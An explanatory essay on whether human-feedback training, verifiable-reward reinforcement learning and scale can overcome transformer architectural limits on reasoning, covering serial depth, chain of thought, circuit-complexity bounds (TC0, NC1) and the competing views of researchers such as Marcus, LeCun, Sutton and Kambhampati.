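# Whether human-feedback training and scale can overcome architectural limits on language model reasoning

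## What an architectural limit is, and what training and scale can change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Almost all such models use a design from 2017 called the transformer, which does a fixed number of computing steps for each word or piece of a word it produces. Some researchers hold that this feature, or one closely related to it, limits how well the models can reason through many steps that depend on one another. Others expect larger models, more data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to overcome any such limit.

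The dispute depends on the difference between a network's architecture and its weights. Engineers fix the architecture before training begins: the number of layers, their width, and how the parts connect. Training then adjusts the weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers. An architectural limit in the strict sense holds for every possible setting of the weights, so further training of the same network can't remove it. People also use the term loosely for any failure that has persisted through a few generations of models, and some of the disagreement comes from switching between the two senses.

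### How a transformer produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns every token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a layer as having two main parts. In a language model, the attention part lets each position in the text gather information from itself and earlier positions, with more weight on the relevant ones. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, which the software adds to the end of the text before starting the next pass.

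The model applies the same number of layers to every token, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a long multiplication. Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 10 at one position can use what layer 9 computed at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 11. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but hardly any more sequential steps.

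Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another before an output appears. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it exactly, as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the shallowest circuit that does the same job as the network. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the paper calculates upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 operations in the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger model therefore has 27 times the parameters but only about 2.6 times the bound. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations to the larger model's bound.

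### A ball under three cups

Someone hides a ball under the left of three cups and makes four swaps: left with middle, middle with right, left with middle, left with right. The ball goes to the middle, then to the right, stays there during the third swap, and ends on the left. Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper on a language model with a mixed design, defines it as working out the state that results from a starting state and a sequence of actions.

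If a model has to name the cup at once, it must make all four updates within a single forward pass. In the most direct method, one layer works out where the ball is after the first swap, a higher layer uses that result to work out where it is after the second, and so on. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe how each update pushes the tracked state further up the stack until the layers run out. With this method, a model has more than enough layers for four swaps but too few for four thousand.

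The model can also write the ball's position after each swap: middle, right, right, left. Each written word goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again, and each step requires only one swap. Intermediate steps that a model writes out and reads back before it answers are called a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each written token to "a kind of recurrent state", and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that enough written steps let a shallow transformer do serial computation that it otherwise could not do.

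Writing out intermediate steps has a large effect in real models. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) tested a range of models on the cup game with ten swaps, where guessing scores 33.3%. When the models answered directly, GPT-4o scored 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.4%, and showing them five solved games first made almost no difference. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o reached 98.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 100%. Smaller models gained less, with GPT-4.1-nano reaching 61.8%. In an earlier test on GPT-3, *Statler* (2023) found that writing the state immediately after each swap clearly beat listing all the states at the end, and the advantage grew with the number of swaps.

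According to Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, open models have barely grown deeper in recent years, and their extra serial steps have come from longer written reasoning. Closed models are harder to judge. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of the company's 2026 model Astra within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. He said this after press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times in each pass.

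### Scale and the kinds of training

Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. More parameters can mean more layers or wider ones, and only more layers add much serial depth. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* also counts two newer quantities that developers scale up, the computation for reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses each time it answers. Increasing the second mostly lengthens the chain of thought, so scaling can now add serial steps without adding layers.

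A base model is trained only to predict text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual amount of training data as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

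Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second network, while keeping the model close to its original version. The method suits qualities that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule, such as how clearly an answer explains the moon landing to a six-year-old.

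Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, where the reward is 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the model can write anything before it, and writing out steps tends to help it answer correctly. A reasoning model is one that has had a lot of this training and writes a long chain of thought before answering.

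When people first asked whether training could overcome architectural limits, they had RLHF in mind. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, recalls that at the start of 2025 every lab used roughly the same recipe: text prediction, then fine-tuning on examples, then RLHF. During that year RLVR became a separate major stage. By December essentially every major developer had released a reasoning model, according to Raschka (2025) in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs grew much longer. Reasoning models still get plenty of RLHF, but most of their training for reasoning now uses RLVR, so judging RLHF alone would leave out the most important method.

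Both methods change a model's weights but add no layers, so the forward pass stays the same depth. They can still teach the model to work through a problem in written steps, which increases the number of serial steps behind an answer.

### What "overcoming" a limit could mean

The debate often runs together three questions about a given task:

1. Compute: can any setting of the weights produce the right answer?
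2. Learn: can training find such a setting?
3. Carry out: does the trained model follow the procedure reliably, including on long problems?

Theorists study the "compute" question under the name expressivity. The answer depends on whether the model must reply in one forward pass or may write steps first. For one pass, *Olmo Hybrid* states the standard result that, if certain widely held conjectures are true, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve inherently sequential problems of every length. Overcoming this kind of limit requires changing the computation itself, through more layers, repeated layers or written steps, rather than adding data. A deeper model can solve longer problems, but if the required depth keeps growing with problem length, any fixed number of layers will be too few for some longer problem.

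A failure to learn can look like an architectural limit, as with chance scores on ten swaps in the cup game. A network does not need a separate layer for each swap, because it can combine them. Swapping left with middle and then middle with right, for example, is a single rearrangement that sends the left cup to the right, the middle cup to the left and the right cup to the middle. A network can merge every neighbouring pair of swaps at the same time, then merge the results, and so on, so ten swaps take four rounds of merging and a thousand take ten. Large models have dozens of layers, so weights that follow ten swaps in one pass very probably exist, but training had not found them. Mozer and colleagues point out that one proof based on this kind of logarithmic saving shows that someone could construct a solution, but leaves open whether a model could learn it. For three cups, *A Fine-Grained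 Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a result under which an idealised transformer of fixed depth can follow the ball through any number of swaps, though the guarantee does not extend to five cups.

Parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is an even plainer case of the "learn" question. One standard theory of what transformers can compute predicts that they can solve it. Yet when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests a problem in the training process. Across seven such theories, predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy, since the latter often rely on weights that a theorist designed by hand. *The Expressive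 Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own proofs, that a transformer able to express a solution may still be hard to train to it.

Overcoming a limit on learning means finding better data, better rewards or an easier route to the same answer without changing the architecture. Cohen and Mooney give an example of an easier route. Fine-tuning a model on final positions alone did not generalise, but reinforcement learning with written steps raised the score of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 37.6% to 92.2% on ten swaps. The architecture still affects what a model learns, because it can make a solution hard to find without ruling it out. Altabaa and colleagues found that the way a network encodes each token's position strongly affects whether it can handle inputs longer than those it trained on, and that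 different tasks need different encodings.

The remaining issue is execution. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) distinguishes what an architecture can represent from what finite trained models achieve, and argues that practical transformers fall far short of what their architecture allows. Current frontier models fit that description. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 on long lists of changes to variables. All did well when each change overwrote a variable with a fixed value. When variables swapped values or grew by a stated amount, accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Each update is trivial on its own, and a model that can write out intermediate steps could in principle work through them one at a time.

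A model that is highly accurate on each step can still fail at long tasks. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it finishes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps almost never. Overcoming this limit means making fewer errors per step, catching the ones that occur, or handing the bookkeeping to a program. Such progress is a matter of degree. On the same assumptions, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

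## The main positions and the reasons given for them

Researchers who agree about how forward passes and written steps work still disagree about how well language models can learn to reason. Some think the architecture will limit them, while others expect larger models and more training to be enough. A third group accepts that a single forward pass is limited but thinks this matters much less once a model can write out steps, use tools and have its work checked.

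### The design is the obstacle

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack symbols and variables. A variable is a placeholder that can stand for anything, like x in the rule "return x unchanged". A person who knows that rule can apply it to a number they have never seen. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus discussed a small network that learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones. Given the odd number 1111, such a network typically outputs 1110, because it has learned what to expect in each position and the last digit was always 0 in training. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables, and he now favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules.

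That network is far simpler than a transformer, which applies the same weights at every position, so the example doesn't carry over directly. But the general worry still applies, because a transformer can also fit its examples without learning the rule behind them. When testers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of unfamiliar environments, Marcus (2026) called the news vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and named robustness as the key question. The report supports his case for symbols more than it supports building them in by hand, because outsiders don't know whether engineers built in this ability or the model learned it in training.

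Yann LeCun objects mainly to the data that language models learn from. He won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He then raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds "world models", according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He uses the term for systems that learn how the world works by observing it and can predict the results of their own actions. He also argues that errors accumulate as a model produces text word by word, but in late 2026 he put more weight on the argument about data.

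In an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun argued that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He compared the amount of text available with the amount of visual data a young child receives. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

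The comparison is in raw bytes, and much of what a child sees is nearly the same from one second to the next. People born blind also learn to reason without visual input. And if missing data were the whole problem, developers could train a transformer on video. LeCun made a stronger argument in Seoul in October 2026, reported by IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His example was driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

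蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 experiment that fits this view. A language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour. The same article quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that "world model" now means whatever current AI lacks, which makes LeCun's claim hard to test.

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In its simplest form, it learns to give similar internal representations to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany web images. They measured how often an item's nearest neighbours in the JEPA matched those in an image model. The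 JEPA scored 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. In a comparison on the same texts, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to match a JEPA.

The test compares representations and involves no reasoning. Language models also score higher as they grow, which suggests that models can learn about the world by predicting text, though slowly. The paper includes a theorem that such models converge on one representation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, replied that the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because it assumes that each observation fully determines the scene, while a caption describes only part of it. Li still accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work best.

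In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) sort failures by type and call some fundamental, meaning that they are usually "intrinsic to LLM architectures" and appear across many tasks. A model may know two facts but fail to combine them, or solve two maths problems separately but fail when one depends on the other. Adding reasoning steps or irrelevant facts makes this worse. Models also confuse old values with newer ones, and even reasoning models miscount.

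The survey's category of fundamental failures includes some that are not strictly architectural. One is the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. Song and colleagues attribute this to training that runs in one direction only, and cite an argument that scale won't fix it because most facts appear rarely in any body of text. But the remedies they describe all change the training data, for example by adding reversed versions of facts. If such changes can fix the failure, the architecture doesn't make it unavoidable. The survey also attributes errors in counting partly to the way software splits text into tokens and to the make-up of the training data.

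Song's own conclusion is fairly mild. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, he said that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures" and that human-level reasoning may need new architectures, better world models and more robust training. He also called language models "clearly part of the AGI picture", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

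### Scale and training are enough

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. Sutton wrote that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and general methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook these programs. Chess programs won through massive search, and speech recognition improved through statistical learning. Sutton thought the same would hold for ideas about objects, space or symbols. He argued that the contents of minds are too complex to write in by hand, so researchers should build methods that can discover them.

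Sutton's essay is about general methods, and he does not claim in it that text prediction is a good one. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. People who cite him to support scaling language models take his argument further than he does.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3. That model had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same architecture, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen attributes this to what a network must learn in order to predict text well. It first learns which words are common, then grammar, then facts. To reduce the remaining errors, it has to predict such things as the next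 line of an argument or what a character in a story knows, and eventually the easiest way to do that is to learn to reason. A small improvement in prediction late in training can therefore bring a large gain in ability.

Branwen also warned that a good answer can prove a model has an ability, but a bad one can't rule it out, because a different prompt might succeed, as one did for GPT-4o on the cup game.

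More recent arguments rely on reinforcement learning as well as text. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver of Google DeepMind and Sutton argued that progress from learning from human text will reach a limit and that systems should generate their own experience. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that he still believed what he had written in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, plenty of broad data, long training and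 an objective that keeps working at larger scale.

These arguments rest on trends, which can stop, and they don't contradict the proofs about fixed depth. Binghui Peng, who helped prove some of those limits, said in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that a larger model can still face problems too large for it. A supporter of scale can accept this, because no user needs a model that handles problems of every possible length, and a reasoning model gains serial steps by writing more.

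### The limit on one pass is real, but a system can get round it

One position is that a language model shouldn't be judged by a single forward pass, because a pass is more like one cycle of a computer's processor than a whole computation. A processor does very little in each cycle, and what the whole machine can compute depends on its memory and on how many cycles it runs.

Complexity theorists support this idea with proofs that writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of those proofs, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that how much of this a real model achieves depends on its training.

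Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, doubts that training will improve language models' reasoning enough, so he adds an outside checker. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues reported that only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced by itself would run without errors and reach the goal. In their framework, the model proposes a plan, separate programs check it and report any faults, and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds of this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems in a block-stacking task.

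Pairing a language model with an external checker is appealing partly because the model can try repeatedly. If it finds a valid plan one time in eight and each try is independent, it has about an 87% chance of finding at least one in 15 tries. Something still has to identify the valid plan, and Kambhampati argues that language models are poor judges of their own plans. An external checker can guarantee only the properties it tests. Programs can check whether a plan follows stated rules or whether code passes its tests, but not whether a business strategy is wise.

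Other hybrids let symbolic software solve problems directly. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without a neural network, which searches for short rules to explain visual puzzles. It scored 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either system alone. Marcus could also cite this result, since his neurosymbolic proposals overlap with this position. He and Kambhampati doubt that a neural network alone will be reliable.

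A harness is the software around a language model that provides memory, tools and repeated calls. Using one makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model. If a model writes and runs a program to multiply two numbers, the system gets the right answer even if the model could not have multiplied them itself.

### Where the positions part

One disagreement is over whether written steps count as the model's own reasoning. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that asking for them is "a trick" and that the result is still next-word prediction. But the steps clearly contribute to the answer in tasks like the cup game. Kambhampati and colleagues argue more narrowly in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that text can help a model reach the right answer without accurately describing how it got there. Experimenters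 can test that by altering the steps and seeing whether the answer changes, but no experiment can settle whether to call the process reasoning "in the human sense", as Nanni puts it.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, and after training solves it nearly every time. A sceptic can say that the ability was already there. Silver and Sutton expect training to go further, because a system that learns from its own attempts can build on each success and reach solutions that its starting version would almost never have found. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe the process as building the checker's feedback into the model. If training only brings out existing abilities, the base model limits what training can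 achieve. Even then, training would make the model much more reliable, which matters for long tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how much a model's success depends on having seen similar problems in training. Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems. According to Quanta Magazine, it then got four-digit by three-digit problems right only 2% of the time. Dziri thinks a model that truly understood the task would have learned the underlying algorithm. But Tom Goldstein and colleagues made a transformer much better at adding long numbers by changing how it encodes the position of each digit. After training on 20-digit numbers, their model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, against about 3% without the change. Failure on unfamiliar lengths can therefore come from a part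 of the design that engineers can fix without replacing the rest of the transformer.

Frontier models are harder to judge because outsiders don't know what they trained on. After OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be a real step towards AGI, or it could be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no value outside fields where answers can be checked. Results of this kind count even less against LeCun's position, since he already grants that language models do well at mathematics. A language model that learned to drive after a few hours of practice would be much stronger evidence against it.

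## Proofs about what one forward pass can compute

Theorists have partly answered the mathematical question of whether any setting of the weights could solve a task in one forward pass. They mainly compare transformers with circuits, which are much simpler machines whose limits mathematicians have studied for decades.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, that each take in bits (zeros and ones) and output a bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists study families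 of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. AND, OR and majority gates may take any number of inputs. As the circuit's input gets longer, the depth stays the same and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

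Majority gates make counting possible. With some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least k of its other inputs are 1. A circuit for parity can therefore test, for every odd k at once, whether exactly k of the bits are 1, and then check whether any test succeeded. This takes the same small number of levels for ten bits as for ten million. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division and sorting as other problems in TC0. Mathematicians have proved that without majority gates, constant depth is not enough even for parity.

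NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve in depth proportional to the logarithm of n, using AND and OR gates with two inputs each. This depth grows slowly with n, since the base-2 logarithm of n is about 10 when n is a thousand and 20 when n is a million. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but no one has proved this.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

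Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only TC0 functions in one pass. They assumed limited numerical precision, meaning that the network stores at most c log n bits at each position, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to identify any other position in the text, but not to store the whole text at one position.

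The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. A string of c log n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of the string by using one gate for each value and looking up the stored answer. This lookup has depth 3, however complicated the function. It covers every operation that involves only one or two positions, including the whole feed-forward network. The remaining operation adds up contributions from all n positions, which majority gates can do in constant depth.

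In each layer, the circuit compares every pair of positions, adds up the scores, scales each position's contribution by its score, adds up the contributions, and applies the feed-forward network. The comparison, the scaling and the feed-forward network are lookups of depth 3, and the other two steps are sums of depth s, so a layer has depth 9 + 2s. A transformer with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so it is constant, as TC0 requires.

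Merrill and Sabharwal more speculatively propose the trade-off named in their title. Transformers train quickly because they process all positions in parallel, but this parallelism also keeps the circuit shallow, so any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. They add that the restriction might even help learning by narrowing the range of solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

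The proof that one pass stays within TC0 needs no unproved assumption. But showing that a transformer can't solve a particular task in one pass also requires showing that the task lies outside TC0, which usually rests on a conjecture. For solving systems of linear equations exactly, the conjecture is that TC0 differs from P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. For some simpler tasks, such as tracking shuffles of five objects, the conjecture is that TC0 differs from NC1. This is a stronger assumption because NC1 lies inside P, so if TC0 differs from NC1 it must also differ from P, but the reverse doesn't follow.

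He and colleagues still listed the question of TC0 and NC1 as open in September 2026. AI systems have since settled many other problems in complexity theory. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, described OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described a further wave in late November, including several proofs that a problem requires at least a certain number of operations. Neither mentions a result on TC0 and NC1, but one could come soon, and it might not be the one researchers expect. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

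### Shuffling five objects

Suppose someone shuffles a row of five objects n times, and the task is to give the final order. Following the objects one shuffle at a time takes n steps, but a circuit can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as with the swaps in the cup game.

One way to write a shuffle is to list where the object in each place goes. The list 2 3 1 4 5 sends the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Suppose the next shuffle is 1 2 4 5 3. The object that started in place 2 moves to place 3 and then to place 4. Doing the same for the others gives the merged shuffle 2 4 1 5 3. Five objects have only 120 possible shuffles, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every pair.

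Merging the shuffles in pairs, round after round, reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in 10 rounds, and a million in 20. Each round has constant depth, so the problem is in NC1. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC1, because David Barrington showed in the 1980s that any NC1 problem can be turned into a sequence of shuffles of five objects. If TC0's constant-depth circuits could follow the shuffles, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class.

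The task is easier with three objects because it reduces to counting. Every rearrangement of three objects is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip that reverses the direction of later rotations. A TC0 circuit can count the flips before each rotation to find its direction, then add up the rotations. The task can be broken down in a similar way for four objects, but not for five.

### A little more depth goes a long way

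If pairs can be merged in about log n rounds, a transformer needs only about log n layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states could do while reading the input once. The shuffle task qualifies because its states are the 120 possible orders. The transformer in the proof repeats the same block of eight layers once per round, and most of the block works out which positions have to merge.

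If each layer can have its own weights, the construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 shuffles, that is 45 layers. By the same formula, 32 layers, as in a small open model, are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 are enough for about 262,000. The paper's introduction omits the rounding and gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000.

The same idea works for checking whether a route connects two points in a network. The transformer first finds all routes of one link, then joins them into routes of up to two links, then four, then eight. With this construction, 80 layers could handle a network of 2.1 billion points. But the input also needs a blank token for every combination of three points, about 10^28 in total, so the construction is impractical and shows only that 80 layers are deep enough. Even a network of 128 points needs about two million blank tokens.

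Making a transformer wider is a poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length. They also trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles, using only the 60 shuffles of five items that an even number of swaps can produce, and recorded the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. It took about 4.8 more layers to double that length, while doubling the width of a six-layer model increased it by only about seven shuffles.

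On the fitted line for depth, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 handles roughly 300 shuffles. If the fitted line for width continued, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match it. That is far beyond the largest width tested, 1,024, but it agrees with the theory that width must grow exponentially. Both lines use the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run could do worse.

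Merging works for shuffles because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, which takes five numbers to describe. A general computation has no such compact summary. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, so a table of what several of its steps do to every state would be impossibly large. Evaluating a circuit from its written description is one such problem, since each gate's output can depend on a long chain of earlier gates. Solving linear equations is another. Both are P-complete, meaning that if either had a very shallow solution, every problem in P would have one too. Merrill and Sabharwal note that unless every problem in P does have one, which is unlikely, even depth that grows with a power of log n is too little for these two problems.

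### How much information one layer can gather

Another line of proof measures how much information attention can carry from one part of a text to another. It doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits, and it gives concrete numbers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies it to function composition, using the answer to one lookup as the input to the next. For example, a model is given the mothers of n people and the professions of n people, and must find the profession of John's mother.

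Their argument uses three imaginary people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Xavier will need Helen's profession, so she has to send him the whole list. If there are n possible professions, the list takes n log₂ n bits.

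A single attention layer is in the same situation. It has several heads, each of which gathers information from the text separately. From the list of professions, each head collects a weighted sum of d numbers, plus one number for the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye's part of the text can contribute only H(d + 1)p bits. The layer therefore can't answer every such question correctly if

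H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and the right side exceeds that once n passes about 14,400 people. The paper also gives a minimum error rate, averaged over random lists and questions. With 30,000 people, this layer must get at least 18% of answers wrong, whatever its weights, and the minimum approaches one third as the list grows. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to one layer of a state-space model, a design that carries a running summary of fixed size through the text, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

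But real models have dozens of layers, and a second layer removes this particular obstacle. The first layer can find Helen's name and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues said that their bound does not hold for several layers, though they suspected that a similar weakness remains.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that on a task requiring a certain chain of L function lookups, a transformer with L layers fails whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), while one with L + 1 layers succeeds at a very modest size. Their prompts give the functions in reverse order, so the information needed last comes first. The order matters because each position in a language model can attend only backwards. If positions could also attend to later ones, about log L layers would be enough.

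This was the first such proof for several layers that did not depend on an unproved conjecture. The exponent shrinks extremely fast as layers are added, and for two layers it is 1/256. A two-layer model with heads of the size above would meet the condition only on a prompt of about 10^1355 tokens. The result shows that adding one layer can do what adding a great deal of width can't, but it doesn't identify any question that a real model must get wrong.

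### From rare failures to failure on almost everything

A proof that a problem lies outside TC0 guarantees only that a constant-depth circuit fails on some inputs, which might be too rare for anyone to notice. He and colleagues therefore ask for the highest accuracy such a circuit can reach on random inputs, which they call the ceiling of the task.

For the 60 shuffles of five objects that use an even number of swaps, the ceiling on accuracy for long sequences is barely above the 1 in 60 expected from guessing. This result assumes a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. The proof disguises a given sequence as a random one. It inserts a random shuffle, followed by the shuffle that undoes it, between every two neighbouring shuffles, and adds random shuffles at both ends. It then merges each original shuffle with the random ones next to it. The result looks completely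 random, but the answer to the original sequence can still be recovered from its answer. A circuit that did noticeably better than guessing on random sequences could therefore solve any sequence by working on many disguised copies and combining the answers, so if some long sequences are too hard for constant-depth circuits, nearly all of them are.

He and colleagues use the ceiling to prove three results about transformers that write out steps. Replacing the steps with text that doesn't depend on them, such as filler words, reduces accuracy to the ceiling or below. If a model beats the ceiling, no constant-depth computation could have written its steps, even approximately. And once the steps are complete, a single pass must be enough to read the answer from them.

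### What follows for training and scale

These bounds hold for every setting of the weights, and RLHF and RLVR change only the weights. So no choice of data or rewards can train a network to do a task in one pass if the bounds rule it out.

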